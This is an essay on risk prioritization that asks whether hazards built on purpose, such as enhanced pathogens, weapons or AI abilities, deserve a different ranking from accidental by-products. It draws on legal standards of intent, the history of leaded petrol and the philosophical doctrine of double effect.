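# Should deliberately developed hazards be ranked differently from accidental ones?

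## Ranking risks, and where a hazard's origin could matter

Governments, companies and charities face more dangers than they can address. Risk prioritization means deciding which risks get attention, money or rules first, and it usually starts with estimates of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Neither estimate includes how the danger came to exist. People deliberately build some dangers, such as weapons, enhanced pathogens and powerful AI systems. Others are side effects of an activity with a different aim, like the smoke from a power station.

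Take two cases. Researchers in a laboratory alter a virus so that it spreads more easily between people, and the more contagious virus is the thing they want, because they mean to study it. Elsewhere a factory makes a solvent, and the process also gives off a toxic by-product that the owners neither wanted nor knew about when they built the plant. Suppose that competent analysts expect each of the two to kill 1,000 people over the next ten years. Should the virus rank higher because someone made it on purpose, or do equal expected deaths mean an equal place on the list? (A factory that learns of its by-product and carries on is a harder case, and depends on what "deliberate" means.)

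### Hazard, risk and priority

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not it ever does. A virus is a hazard even while it sits in a locked freezer. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018), from the field's main professional society, lists pathogens as hazards alongside explosions, toxic materials and information that sets off a panic. An ability can also be a hazard. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats an AI model's abilities in biology or chemistry as the hazard, since the same ability can serve medical research or a weapons maker.

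Risk is the chance that a hazard causes harm, taken together with how bad the harm would be. The simplest way to put a number on it is to multiply:

expected harm = probability × severity

If the virus has a 1% chance of escaping over the decade and an escape would kill 100,000 people, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths, the same as for the by-product if it is practically certain to kill 1,000 people. Aven and colleagues also give a longer version, which multiplies the chance that the hazardous event occurs, the chance that people are exposed if it does, and the expected damage if both happen. The longer version is useful because each factor can be reduced in a different way. Better laboratory seals lower the chance of an escape, quarantine lowers the chance of exposure, and a vaccine or good treatment lowers the damage.

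Expected harm is an average, and a risk-averse decision maker gives extreme outcomes more weight than an average does. For this reason, Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, calls it a "simple but insufficient" definition of risk. A risk-averse person would worry more about the virus, with its small chance of 100,000 deaths, than about the by-product, with its steady toll. This preference is separate from a concern about origin, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who fears the virus more because it could kill 100,000 people at once should fear a natural virus with the same odds just as much.

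The size of a risk also differs from its priority. What a person with a budget needs to know is how much harm the budget would prevent:

priority = expected harm averted ÷ effort

Effort here covers money, staff time and other scarce resources. If a given sum would avert 50 expected deaths when spent on the laboratory and 400 when spent on the factory, the factory comes first, although the two risks are the same size. The biosecurity chapter *Resource Allocation* criticises schemes that rank invasive species by the threat they pose, because the rankings give little or no information about how much a project would reduce risk. *Challenges to environmental engineers* reports that a subcommittee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board similarly concluded, around 1990, that the agency should set priorities by the potential for reducing risk.

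Even with the better formula, working down a priority list can fail to select the best set of measures when their benefits are uncertain and correlated, as Cox (2009) showed in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*. Two laboratory safeguards might both look excellent on their own but depend on the same inspectors. A cautious buyer might then prefer one of them plus something unrelated, but ranking the measures individually would not show this. The formula is good enough for comparing two hazards, but it is not a complete method for allocating a budget.

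### Origin and use

"Deliberate" can describe a hazard's origin, meaning how it came to exist, or its use, meaning whether someone inflicts the harm on purpose or it happens by accident. The two vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Someone inflicts the harm on purpose | The harm happens by accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberately developed hazard** | A weapon fired in war | An enhanced pathogen that escapes from a laboratory |
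| **Side-effect hazard** | An unplanned AI ability that criminals exploit | Ordinary pollution, such as city smog |

The weapon and the smog are the easy cases because their origin and use are either both deliberate or both accidental. The escaped pathogen is harder to classify because people made it on purpose but released it by accident. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report makes the same distinction when it warns that the risk of accidental release persists whether the research is peaceful or nefarious.

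In the AI example, by contrast, the hazard arises by accident and is then misused deliberately. AI models sometimes acquire abilities that their developers did not specifically train for, called emergent abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these fairly strictly as abilities that arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict even with full information about the training. It also documents criminals using AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail. The cell in the table combines the two, and requires only that a criminal find a use for an ability that nobody planned.

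To isolate the effect of origin, one has to compare hazards within a column of the table. An escaped virus can be compared with factory pollution because both harms are accidents. Comparing a missile strike with factory pollution changes both origin and use, so a reader who finds the missile worse cannot tell which of the two is responsible. It seems likely that much of the intuition that built hazards are worse comes from this diagonal comparison, because people picture the weapon being used in an attack.

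Many of the schemes that institutions and researchers use to sort risks record how a hazard is used (the table's columns) but not how it originated (the rows). In risk analysis generally, Aven and colleagues note, "safety" sometimes covers only unintentional events, while "security" concerns intentional acts by intelligent actors. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies this distinction to AI. It calls theLINE a difference in the "origin" of the risk, but it separates accidental behaviour from attacks by malicious people, which is a difference in use as the table defines it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written for Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) group risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because stopping a hostile user takes different measures from stopping an AI system that knowingly works against its developer.

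Records of actual incidents can also leave out a hazard's origin. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has coders record whether each harm arose from the use the provider intended or from misuse. Misuse includes cases where someone used a system that worked as designed to cause harm, and cases where a fraudster exploited a harmful ability that had surprised the developer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety known as the Columbia Convening, is a partial exception. Its category of "intentional" harms covers bad intent by either the builder or the user, so a model built to spread misinformation gets the same label as an ordinary model that someone misuses.

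Britain's national risk register shows how splitting risks by use, malicious or non-malicious, affects a ranking. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes 95 entries, counting linked scenarios, which officials score from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. For floods, accidents and other non-malicious risks, likelihood means the chance of the event in the next five years. For malicious risks, it means the chance in the next two, because such threats can change much faster. Taken at face value, these definitions can put equally likely events in different bands. An event with a steady 2% chance each year has about a 10% chance over five years and a 4% chance over two, so it falls in the 5–25% band if it is an accident and the 1–5% band if it is an attack. The reason for the shorter window is sensible, but anyone comparing an attack with an accident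 on the published chart needs to know about the difference.

The same chart also shows that a risk's cause may make little difference to its final position. Disruption to space-based services appears in the register three times, as a deliberate act, an accident and a result of severe space weather, and all three entries sit in the same cell. According to the guide, the country prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, regardless of their cause.

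### Five places where origin could enter

None of this settles whether origin ought to count. It could do so only by changing something that goes into the ranking, and there are five candidates. To make room for all of them, the priority formula needs one more term, a weight, which multiplies a harm in addition to its estimated probability and size:

priority = weight × expected harm averted ÷ effort

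In ordinary practice the weight is 1 and nobody writes it down.

First, a hazard's origin could affect the probability of harm. People who have built a dangerous thing on purpose may store it, copy it or want to use it, any of which could make harm more likely. But they also know that it exists, which the owners of the factory did not, so somebody can guard it.

Origin might also affect severity. The researchers selected their virus for the property that makes it dangerous, while the by-product's toxicity is incidental. But a poison can keep spreading for years if no one is looking for it.

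A third possibility is that the two hazards are equal in every measurable respect, but deaths from one of them still count for more. This is a claim about value, which the weight expresses. If the weight on deliberately developed hazards were 1.5, the virus's 1,000 expected deaths would count as 1,500, and the virus would move up the list even though no one's beliefs about viruses had changed.

A hazard's origin could also affect its tractability, meaning how much a given effort would reduce the risk. The researchers chose to make the virus and could choose not to, which might take far less effort than redesigning a chemical process. But if a second laboratory then makes the same virus, much of the benefit is lost. We need numbers to judge whether deliberate hazards really are easier to stop.

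The last consideration is the burden of proof, which determines who has to show what before anyone acts. A regulator could require the laboratory to show that its experiment is safe before starting, but let the factory run until someone shows that it does harm. The burden of proof has no term in the formula, but it affects what people do while evidence for the other terms is missing, which may be most of the time for new hazards.

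Three of the five (probability, severity and tractability) are matters of fact, at least in principle. If origin affects them, a careful estimate already includes that effect, and an analyst who then adds a weight because "engineered things are more dangerous" counts it twice. Origin would matter in its own right only through the weight. The following sections test the five in turn, first as arguments and then against the rules that regulators, treaty negotiators and AI developers have written.

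### Keeping estimates apart from preferences

Risk analysts try to keep what they believe about a hazard separate from how much they mind it, partly to avoid double counting. Paté-Cornell argues that a risk analysis should rest on facts and be independent of the decision maker's preferences, which belong to the later stage of deciding what to do. Preferences that enter earlier bias the estimates. They also make risks harder to compare, because a person dividing a budget cannot tell whether an expert who calls one risk "serious" and another "moderate" is expressing knowledge, fear or wishes. Paté-Cornell also holds that there is no right or wrong attitude to risk. Two officials can therefore accept the same estimate for the virus and disagree about what to spend on it without either being wrong about the virus.

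Public bodies also separate the assessment of risk from policy judgments about it. The US National Academies describe risk analysis as estimating the probability and size of bad outcomes, and risk management as weighing the alternatives while also considering social, economic and political concerns. Britain's product safety regulator, OPSS, has a separate step called risk evaluation, in which officials combine the finished assessment with policy considerations such as public perception. Any weight given to a hazard's deliberate origin would belong at that step.

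One of Paté-Cornell's own examples suggests why it is useful to keep feelings out of risk estimates. She and her colleagues studied the risk of anaesthesia to surgical patients, who suffer severe accidents (death or brain damage) in roughly one operation in 10,000. Worry about anaesthetists who abused drugs or alcohol had prompted the work, but the analysis found that such abuse was not a major contributor. Most of the risk attributable to practitioners came from routine problems such as distraction and incompetence. Formal recertification would cut the risk per operation by 23 to 29%, annual simulator training by 16%, and better supervision of trainees by 14%. The parallel with origin is loose, since these are causes of accidents and not kinds of hazard. Still, a drunk anaesthetist is blameworthy in a way that a distracted one is not, and the blameworthy cause had drawn attention out of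 proportion to the deaths it explained. The study could not have found this if the hospitals' feelings had gone into the estimates.

Friedman observes, in an undated draft on reactions to risk, that much of the existing literature does not explicitly distinguish factual beliefs from policy preferences. People who campaign against alarmist views of terrorism, for instance, assume that voters would give it lower priority if they stopped exaggerating the damage. That may be true, but a voter might know the casualty figures and still want terrorism near the top of the list. A survey that asks only for the ranking cannot show whether it reflects a mistaken belief about the damage or a policy preference. Evidence that the public ranks deliberately developed hazards first would have the same limitation.

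MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, reports that many philosophers and statisticians think risk assessors have a moral duty to let the consequences of being wrong affect which models and hypotheses they adopt. On this view, an analyst who doubts whether the virus can spread through the air should demand less evidence before assuming that it can, because wrongly assuming that it can't could kill many people. MacGillivray rejects this argument and defends value-neutral assessment. He thinks the argument treats science as the testing of null hypotheses, which he considers a poor model of what risk assessors do. An analyst can often avoid the dispute by reporting the uncertainty, say a 30% chance of airborne spread, and letting the decision maker choose how cautious to be. That is harder when a rule requires a yes or no answer, such as whether an experiment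 may go ahead, because choosing how much evidence to demand then means choosing where the burden of proof lies.

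## What makes a hazard deliberate: purpose, knowledge and foresight

Suppose that in the third year the factory's chemist discovers the toxic by-product and tells the owners, who keep the plant running. They still don't want the by-product, but they now make it knowingly. Is it a deliberately developed hazard from then on? That depends on whether "deliberate" requires wanting a thing or only knowing about it, and on what exactly a person has to know. Lawyers have precise definitions for similar questions because verdicts depend on them. But they use those definitions to assign blame for harm that has usually already happened, so the definitions need some adapting before we can use them to sort hazards that may never hurt anyone.

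### The ladder of mental states

The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US states to adopt, distinguishes four states of mind. For a crime that involves a result, such as a death, they are:

- purpose: causing the result is the person's conscious object;
- knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain, wanted or not;
- recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result;
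- negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but ought to be aware of it.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from the way a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. The four states of mind are ranked, because proof of a higher one always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Owners who ran the factory to poison their neighbours would act with purpose. If they only wanted solvent but knew that the poisoning was practically certain, they would act with knowledge. Owners who disregarded a chemist's warning might be reckless, and owners who never wondered what came out of the chimney might be negligent. For offences of absolute liability, the state of mind doesn't matter.

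Rules about hazards can require different levels of intent or foresight, or none. A purpose test applies only if the actor aimed at a stated result. A foreseeability test, which is close to a negligence standard, applies if a reasonable actor would have expected the result. An effect test applies whatever the actor wanted or expected.

The lower half of the ladder is awkward for sorting hazards because it depends on whether a risk was "unjustifiable", while purpose and knowledge depend only on what the person wanted and believed. Whether a laboratory director who takes a known risk is reckless, for example, depends partly on how valuable the research is. Two analysts could therefore agree about everything the director believed and still classify the hazard differently, which brings back the mixture of facts and preferences that risk analysts try to avoid.

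"Intent" is a less reliable word than any of the four. In the *Model Penal Code*, "intentionally" means only "purposely". The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US civil liability law, defines intent more broadly. Under its definition, which the legal-education publisher CALI reprints, a person intends a consequence if she acts with the purpose of producing it or knows that it is substantially certain to result. Owners who know about the poisoning but don't want it therefore act with intent under the *Restatement* but not under the code. An older edition of the *Restatement* gives the example of a man who throws a bomb into an office to kill its occupant, knowing that the occupant's stenographer is also there. He doesn't want to hurt the stenographer, but he is liable to her for an intentional wrong.

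### Statistical knowledge

A company that has built many skyscrapers can predict that someone will probably die building the next one. Suppose that 2,000 people work on it and that each independently has a 1 in 500 chance of being killed (a high figure, chosen for easy arithmetic). The company should expect four deaths, and

chance of at least one death = 1 − (1 − 1/500)^2000 ≈ 98%

That is close to practical certainty, yet the deaths do not legally count as intended. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons discussed the skyscraper in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) and gave a qualified defence of the law's leniency. The company has statistical knowledge, which means it knows somebody will die but not who. Death remains very unlikely for any particular worker.

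A Texas case shows how strictly courts can define intentional injury. Fabian Escobedo, a tanker driver, worked 137 hours in eight days before he died in May 2012, when his truck left the road. Workers' compensation in Texas gives employees quick but limited benefits, and in exchange they generally cannot sue unless the employer injured them intentionally. Escobedo's manager swore that the company had pushed drivers to work illegal hours and falsify their logs. He also swore that when he warned that a driver was going to get killed, the operations manager answered, "we will cross that bridge when we come to it." In *Mo-Vac Service Company, Inc. v. Escobedo* (2020), Chief Justice Hecht accepted this account for the sake of argument and still ruled for the company, because the employer had to believe that a particular injury to a particular employee was substantially certain, and knowing that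 some driver would crash some day was not enough.

The *Restatement* suggests a slightly broader test, which would count harm as intentional if it was nearly certain to befall someone in a small group of potential victims in a localized area. Hecht objected that nobody could say how small the group or the area had to be. But his main concern was to protect the compensation system from a flood of lawsuits, so the ruling is weak evidence about how culpable the company was. Ohio's courts once took a broader view. An appeals court there wrote in *2015 Ohio 688* (2015) that critics had attacked earlier decisions for asking whether an employer had deliberately created a hazard that was substantially certain to injure someone, rather than whether the employer meant to injure anyone.

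The Texas requirement would not work for ranking hazards, because almost all the victims on a priority list are statistical. Nobody can name the 1,000 people the factory is expected to kill. If a hazard counted as deliberate only when its victims could be named, no large public hazard would qualify.

Suppose a laboratory director approves an experiment knowing that it has a 5% chance of starting an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. The director does not knowingly cause an epidemic, since 5% is nowhere near practical certainty. The approval is reckless at most, and not even that if the research justifies the risk. But the experiment's expected toll is 5,000 deaths, over a thousand times the skyscraper's. The ladder doesn't reflect this difference in scale because it measures only how sure a person is of a result.

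Whether anyone is close to certain of causing an epidemic also depends on how the decisions are grouped. If sixty directors each approve one such experiment, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one epidemic is about 95%. None of the directors is close to certain of causing one, but a single institute that ran all sixty experiments would be, even though the hazard is the same.

Each director knows for certain that the experiment carries the 5% risk. Taking that risk is a deliberate choice, even though the epidemic would be an accident. Since priority lists rank risks, it seems that a definition of a deliberate hazard should capture knowledge of the risk.

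### Three things a maker can know

The *Model Penal Code* defines knowledge separately for a person's conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result. It requires awareness of the conduct and circumstances, but practical certainty about the result. Similarly, the maker of a hazard can know that she is making the thing, that it has a dangerous property, or that harm will follow. "Knowingly built" could mean any of these, so people who disagree about whether it applies may be using it in different senses.

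| What the makers know | They are making it | It has the dangerous property | Harm will follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon | Yes | Yes, and they want it to | Sometimes: likely for a shell ordered in wartime, not for a deterrent |
| Leaded petrol in 1923 | Yes | Yes for the undiluted additive; unclear for the exhaust | No, despite warnings |
| A virus made more contagious for vaccine research | Yes | Yes, and they want it to | No; they expect to contain it |
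| An AI model that learns to hack by learning to code | Yes | Perhaps not at first; more likely with later models | No |

The first column doesn't help distinguish the cases, because everyone on the list knows they are making something. The last column excludes too much. If a deliberate hazard required knowledge that harm would follow, a nuclear missile built as a deterrent would not qualify, since its makers hope never to fire it. (The *Model Penal Code* generally treats a conditional purpose as a purpose, so a government that plans to kill only if attacked may still have the purpose of killing, but that concerns using the missile, not building it.) In civil law, CALI's casebook explains, most intentional wrongs don't require the person to have intended the injury that happened. Someone who means to hit another person's face can be liable for the bruise without having wanted to cause one.

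The cases do differ in how the makers regard the dangerous property. The weapon's makers want it to explode. The vaccine researchers want their virus to spread easily, but only so they can learn what a vaccine would have to stop. Philosophers give much weight to the difference between a means and a side effect, but whichever term applies, the researchers know what they have made. Another vaccine team, whose project has the same name and the same respectable goal, might alter a virus only to make it grow faster in the laboratory, and be surprised to find that it also spreads more easily.

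In the AI case, a developer trains a model to write and repair software, and the model gets good at finding flaws in code, including some that would let an intruder in. The first developer to see this might honestly say that nobody planned it. A developer who has seen it happen in three earlier models can hardly say that about a fourth trained in the same way. The hacking ability is still not the aim, but it is no longer emergent in the strict sense of being hard to predict.

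### Leaded petrol, from 1921 to the present

Leaded petrol shows that a hazard can change category over time. In *Ethyl*, Kovarik (2005) harshly criticises the companies involved but relies heavily on their own letters and memos. On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, a combustion fault that limits their power. The researchers wanted better engines, and the additive cost only a penny per gallon of petrol.

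Lead had been known to be poisonous since antiquity, and people raised concerns about leaded petrol before it went on sale in February 1923. One chemist who had worked on the fuel's lead compound for years called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether leaded petrol might be a serious menace to public health. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

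The additive created two hazards. The first was to the workers who made it, who breathed concentrated lead vapour. Seven died between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924 at plants in Ohio and New Jersey. In October 1924, five more died within a week at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, after delusions and violent spasms. By then the companies plainly knew about the danger. DuPont's engineers had visited the refinery a month earlier and called its precautions "grossly inadequate".

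The other hazard was to everyone who breathed exhaust or lived with its dust, and it is harder to say when the makers knew about this one. The companies argued that dilution made the fuel safe. In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. The Public Health Service held a conference that May and appointed a committee of medical experts. In January 1926 the committee found that there were, for the time being, "no good grounds" for a ban, but it warned that wider use might prove more hazardous and that the investigation must continue.

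Independent research then stalled for about forty years, while the lead industry funded its own studies. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the northern hemisphere's air held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol on 6 December 1973. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, describe drafting it as young EPA employees. They recall that many scientists still denied any health effect, citing a large literature that the industry had mostly shaped. The United States had taken leaded petrol off the market by 1986, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) cites an estimate that the ban prevents more than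 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

The public hazard was deliberate from February 1923 if it is enough that the makers knew undiluted tetraethyl lead was poisonous. But the danger to the public was that years of exposure to diluted exhaust could harm people, and in 1923 the makers had strong warnings of that and no measurements. The 1926 report gave them some excuse for thinking the exhaust safe, though its estimate of exposure relied on a company test which suggested that most of the lead stayed in the engine. That excuse grew weaker after 1965, and by the end of 1973 the government had formally concluded that the emissions endangered health. Any company that carried on after that knew at least that it was probably poisoning people.

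Aviation fuel is a clearer example. Many small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded petrol. The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) reports that the EPA determined in October 2023 that emissions from these aircraft contribute to air pollution that may endanger public health. The *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, sets out how to end the use of leaded fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. In the meantime, airports must keep offering it until safe replacements for the whole fleet are widely accessible, the FAA (2026) explained when it released the plan. Officials know about the lead but still require airports to supply the fuel, because they want to avoid disrupting flights during the changeover. Their knowledge makes the hazard deliberate, even though their decision may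 well be justified.

Discovering a hazard does not by itself change how many people it kills. But if deliberate hazards carried a weight of 1.5, the factory's by-product would move up the priority list when the owners read the chemist's report and decided to carry on. Owners who expected this would have a reason not to commission a report.

### Proof, organizations and wilful blindness

Courts seldom have a confession, so they infer what people believed from what they knew and did. Hecht contrasts Escobedo's death with an earlier Texas case, in which a driver reported that his truck's tyres were cracked and bald. His supervisor told him to take the truck or walk. After one tyre blew out about 70 miles into the trip, a second supervisor ordered him to continue. Another tyre blew out 60 miles later and flipped the truck. Nobody had admitted expecting a crash, but the court thought the circumstances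 were enough to send the question of intent to trial.

The same words can also support opposite conclusions. Escobedo's manager took the remark about crossing that bridge as proof that the company expected a death, while Hecht thought it showed only an awareness that a crash was possible. If judges with sworn evidence disagree with witnesses about a single sentence, an analyst who has to guess the motives behind hundreds of hazards will often be wrong. Knowledge of a property is usually easier to establish than purpose, because test results and warning letters document it.

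In an organization, knowledge may also be spread across many people. A dispatcher knows the drivers' hours, a clerk knows that the logs are false, and a company doctor knows what sleeplessness does to reaction times, but perhaps none of them knows all three. The *Model Penal Code* counts corporations as persons where relevant, so a company can in principle act knowingly, but the code's definition of knowledge doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. In the Texas case, gaps in knowledge helped the employer. Escobedo's manager said that production demands had left him too busy to monitor each driver's hours, and Hecht cited this as one reason to doubt that the company believed Escobedo's crash was substantially certain. An AI developer could have a similar gap if its security testers found that a model could hack but the managers who approved the model's release never read the results.

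Lawyers call it wilful blindness when people arrange not to know something. The *Model Penal Code* covers much of this by treating a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless she actually believes that it does not. An owner who strongly suspects that the fumes are toxic and cancels the test would therefore count as knowing. The rule gives no figure for "high", applies to existing facts, not future results, and does not cover an owner who never suspected anything, however careless she was.

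The exception for actual belief is hard to apply to Midgley. He had sold the fuel without data on its dangers, and General Motors' contract with the US Bureau of Mines, which tested the exhaust on animals, gave the company control over when the results came out. That looks like wilful blindness. But Kovarik reports that at a press conference on 30 October 1924, Midgley poured a clear liquid over his hands and sniffed the bottle for a minute to show reporters how safe it was. Although he already knew that workers had died, he may have believed the fuel was safe, or he may have been putting on a show. Under the rule, his actual belief would determine whether he "knew" of the danger.

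### A working definition

A hazard is deliberately developed if its makers intend to create the dangerous thing or property, or if they know they are creating it and carry on. They need not want or expect anyone to be harmed. The relevant property is the one that puts the hazard on the list. The makers of leaded petrol knew it would burn, but it is listed because of the danger from its lead, so what matters is whether they knew about that danger.

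People count as knowing about a hazard if they are aware that it is highly probable and choose not to check, unless they actually believe otherwise. An organization's knowledge includes whatever the people with the power to stop the work know, and anything they have arranged not to hear. A maker who fails to foresee what a reasonable maker would have foreseen may be negligent, but this does not count as knowing, and the hazard remains a side effect.

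Owners can only be said to carry on once they have had time to stop. Under the *Model Penal Code*, possession counts as an act once a person has been aware of her control over a thing for long enough to have got rid of it. By analogy, owners who learn of the by-product have deliberately developed a hazard if they are still running the line a year later, but not if they shut it down within days.

A by-product that its makers know about is also a side effect, since the activity is aimed at something else. It counts here as deliberate by knowledge, whereas the weapon and the more contagious virus are deliberate by aim. The labels are separate because some arguments apply to only one of the two kinds. For example, makers who aim at a dangerous property may try to strengthen it, which makers who merely know about it usually have no reason to do.

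Under the knowledge half of the definition, a hazard is deliberate only if its maker could also stop it. Most drivers know that cars cause city smog, but no single driver can end it by staying at home, so it remains a side-effect hazard. A power station operator who knows the harm the smoke does and could fit a filter is in the same position as the factory's owners.

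## Whether a harm counts for more because someone chose it

Suppose that the contagious virus and the factory's by-product really are equal in expected deaths, and that preventing a death costs the same in both cases. Then only the weight could put one above the other. A weight greater than 1 needs a moral argument, and the most familiar one goes like this:

1. Intended harm is morally worse than harm of the same size that a person foresees but doesn't intend.
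2. The morally worse a harm is, the stronger its claim to prevention.
3. Intended harm therefore deserves extra weight when people decide what to prevent.

Philosophers have argued about the first premise for centuries but have paid much less attention to the second. Even if both are true, the conclusion is about intended harm, and applying it to hazards that people built on purpose takes a further step.

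### The doctrine of double effect

The usual support for the first premise is the doctrine of double effect. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, describes it as the view that people may sometimes bring about bad effects, even the deaths of innocents, as long as they don't intend those effects as an end or a means. The good they achieve must also be large enough to justify the harm.

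Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes a standard pair of examples from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Terror Bomber attacks a school because the children's deaths will demoralize the enemy. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will kill the children in the school beside it. The children die in both cases, and the two raids weaken the enemy equally. Many people think that Strategic Bomber's raid might be permissible and that Terror Bomber's is not. Bratman, who was mainly interested in the psychology of intention, pointed out that one can accept the distinction between means and side effects without thinking that it matters so much morally.

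A milder version of the doctrine suits priority-setting better because it doesn't forbid intended harm outright. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a reason good enough to justify causing a harm as a side effect might not be good enough to justify causing the same harm as a means. For example, a raid that kills 10 bystanders as a side effect might have to save 20 people to be justified, while a raid that uses the 10 deaths as a means might have to save 100. This resembles a multiplier for intended harm, but it applies to the justification the bomber needs before acting, and it leaves open how much a third party should do to stop the raid.

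People's ordinary moral judgments are roughly in line with this. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated a 2002 experiment in which people judged actions that cause harm as a by-product to be more moral than actions that cause it directly. They found the same preference among 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation, compared with 0.7 in the original, so the intuition is real but weaker than it first appeared.

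But the bomber cases may not test it well. Di Nucci argues in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that they leave out what the two pilots believe. If both think that destroying the plant would weaken the enemy as much as killing the children, Terror Bomber's choice to kill the children is gratuitous, and readers may be condemning that. If their beliefs differ, Strategic Bomber might also have attacked the school had she thought it would work. Frances Kamm goes further and describes cases in which she thinks terror bombing, even of noncombatants, would be permissible. She thinks the doctrine is a poor justification for collateral deaths, and that a better one would consider how far different groups in a conflict are protected against being harmed.

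Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon raise a more basic objection to the doctrine. If a pilot asks whether she may bomb the munitions plant, given that the children next door will die, Thomson thought it would be odd to reply that it depends on what she would be intending. The pilot needs to know about the plant, the children and the course of the war, and examining her own motives would not help her decide. Scanlon similarly separated whether an act is permissible from what the agent's reasons reveal about the agent. On this view Terror Bomber is a worse person than Strategic Bomber, or at least acts from worse reasons, but the intention by itself doesn't make the raid impermissible.

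Defenders of the doctrine can answer that the intuition about the two raids persists, and that many long-standing moral beliefs seem to depend on it. McMahan notes that until about forty years before he wrote, most moral philosophers agreed that intention affects whether an act is permissible. Scanlon's side can explain part of the intuition by the fact that intentions help to predict behaviour. If the children moved to another town, Terror Bomber would follow them and Strategic Bomber wouldn't. But that makes intent evidence about how likely the harm is, and an estimate of expected deaths should already take that evidence into account.

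If Thomson and Scanlon are right, intent would make the bomber more blameworthy but would not make the harm worse. The first premise would then be true only as a claim about blame, which doesn't support the argument, because someone dividing a safety budget needs a reason to think the harm itself is worse.

### Few builders intend harm

The doctrine also doesn't cover every deliberately developed hazard, because it singles out harm that people intend, and people can develop a hazard deliberately without intending harm. The virus researchers didn't want an epidemic, either as an end or as a means, so deaths from an escape would be unintended, just like deaths from the by-product.

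A weight based on double effect would therefore follow a hazard's use and ignore its origin. It would apply to a fraud committed with an AI ability that nobody planned, because the fraudster intends the harm, and it would not apply to the escape of a virus that people engineered with great care. Suppose that 900 of the virus's 1,000 expected deaths come from accidental escape and the other 100 from the chance that somebody steals and releases it. With a weight of 1.5 on intended harm, the total is

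900 + (1.5 × 100) = 1,050

That is a 5% increase, which would rarely change a ranking. A natural virus would get the same increase if terrorists were equally likely to steal it from a hospital freezer.

Weapons are the obvious exception, since they are often meant to harm people, though deterrents are again difficult to place. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a version of the doctrine that might include them. According to an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn thought that some of the harms the doctrine seems to condemn are not strictly intended, and he based the distinction on whether an agent's plan works by involving the victims. A missile aimed at a city influences the enemy government through the people who live there, whereas a laboratory's plan involves nobody outside the building and would go better if no outsider were ever exposed to the virus.

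To rescue the argument, one could broaden its first premise to say that harm is worse if someone knowingly risked it. This would cover the laboratory, and also the factory once its owners had read the chemist's report. But the broader premise loses the support of double effect, which treats harm that is foreseen but not intended more leniently than intended harm. Its remaining support is the idea that people who knowingly endanger others deserve more blame than people who do so in ignorance. That is plausible, and it is partly why lawyers grade states of mind, but it is again a claim about blame rather than about how bad the harm is.

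### Whom to rescue first

The second premise concerns what everyone else should do about a wrong. Thomson opened an essay on killing and letting die by saying that it may matter a great deal morally whether a death comes from natural causes or at another person's hands. In her first example, Alfred wants his wife dead and puts cleaning fluid in her coffee. Suppose a second woman has swallowed the same amount by mistake, and a neighbour has one dose of antidote. The women are the same age and equally ill. Alfred has fled and will never hurt anyone again, so saving his wife has no extra benefit for public safety. Should the neighbour give the antidote to Alfred's wife or toss a coin?

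Philosophers seem to have written little about this choice, though they have written a lot about whether someone may kill one person to save others. There is a case for saving Alfred's wife. Fosl (2005), answering a reader's question about what distinguishes murder from other deaths, points out that murder also violates the victim's rights to liberty and life. If violations of rights are bad in themselves, the neighbour who saves her prevents both a death and a successful murder, while saving the other woman prevents only a death.

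On the other side, the two deaths seem equally bad for the women who would die. On a common account, death is bad for someone because it deprives her of the life she would otherwise have had, and each woman stands to lose the same amount. The woman who made the mistake could reasonably ask why her life should count for less because nobody tried to kill her. Her complaint is stronger when more lives are at stake. If killings have a weight of 1.5, a rescuer should let one more person die to reduce the number of murders, saving three people whom Alfred has poisoned rather than four who drank the fluid by accident, since 3 × 1.5 is more than 4.

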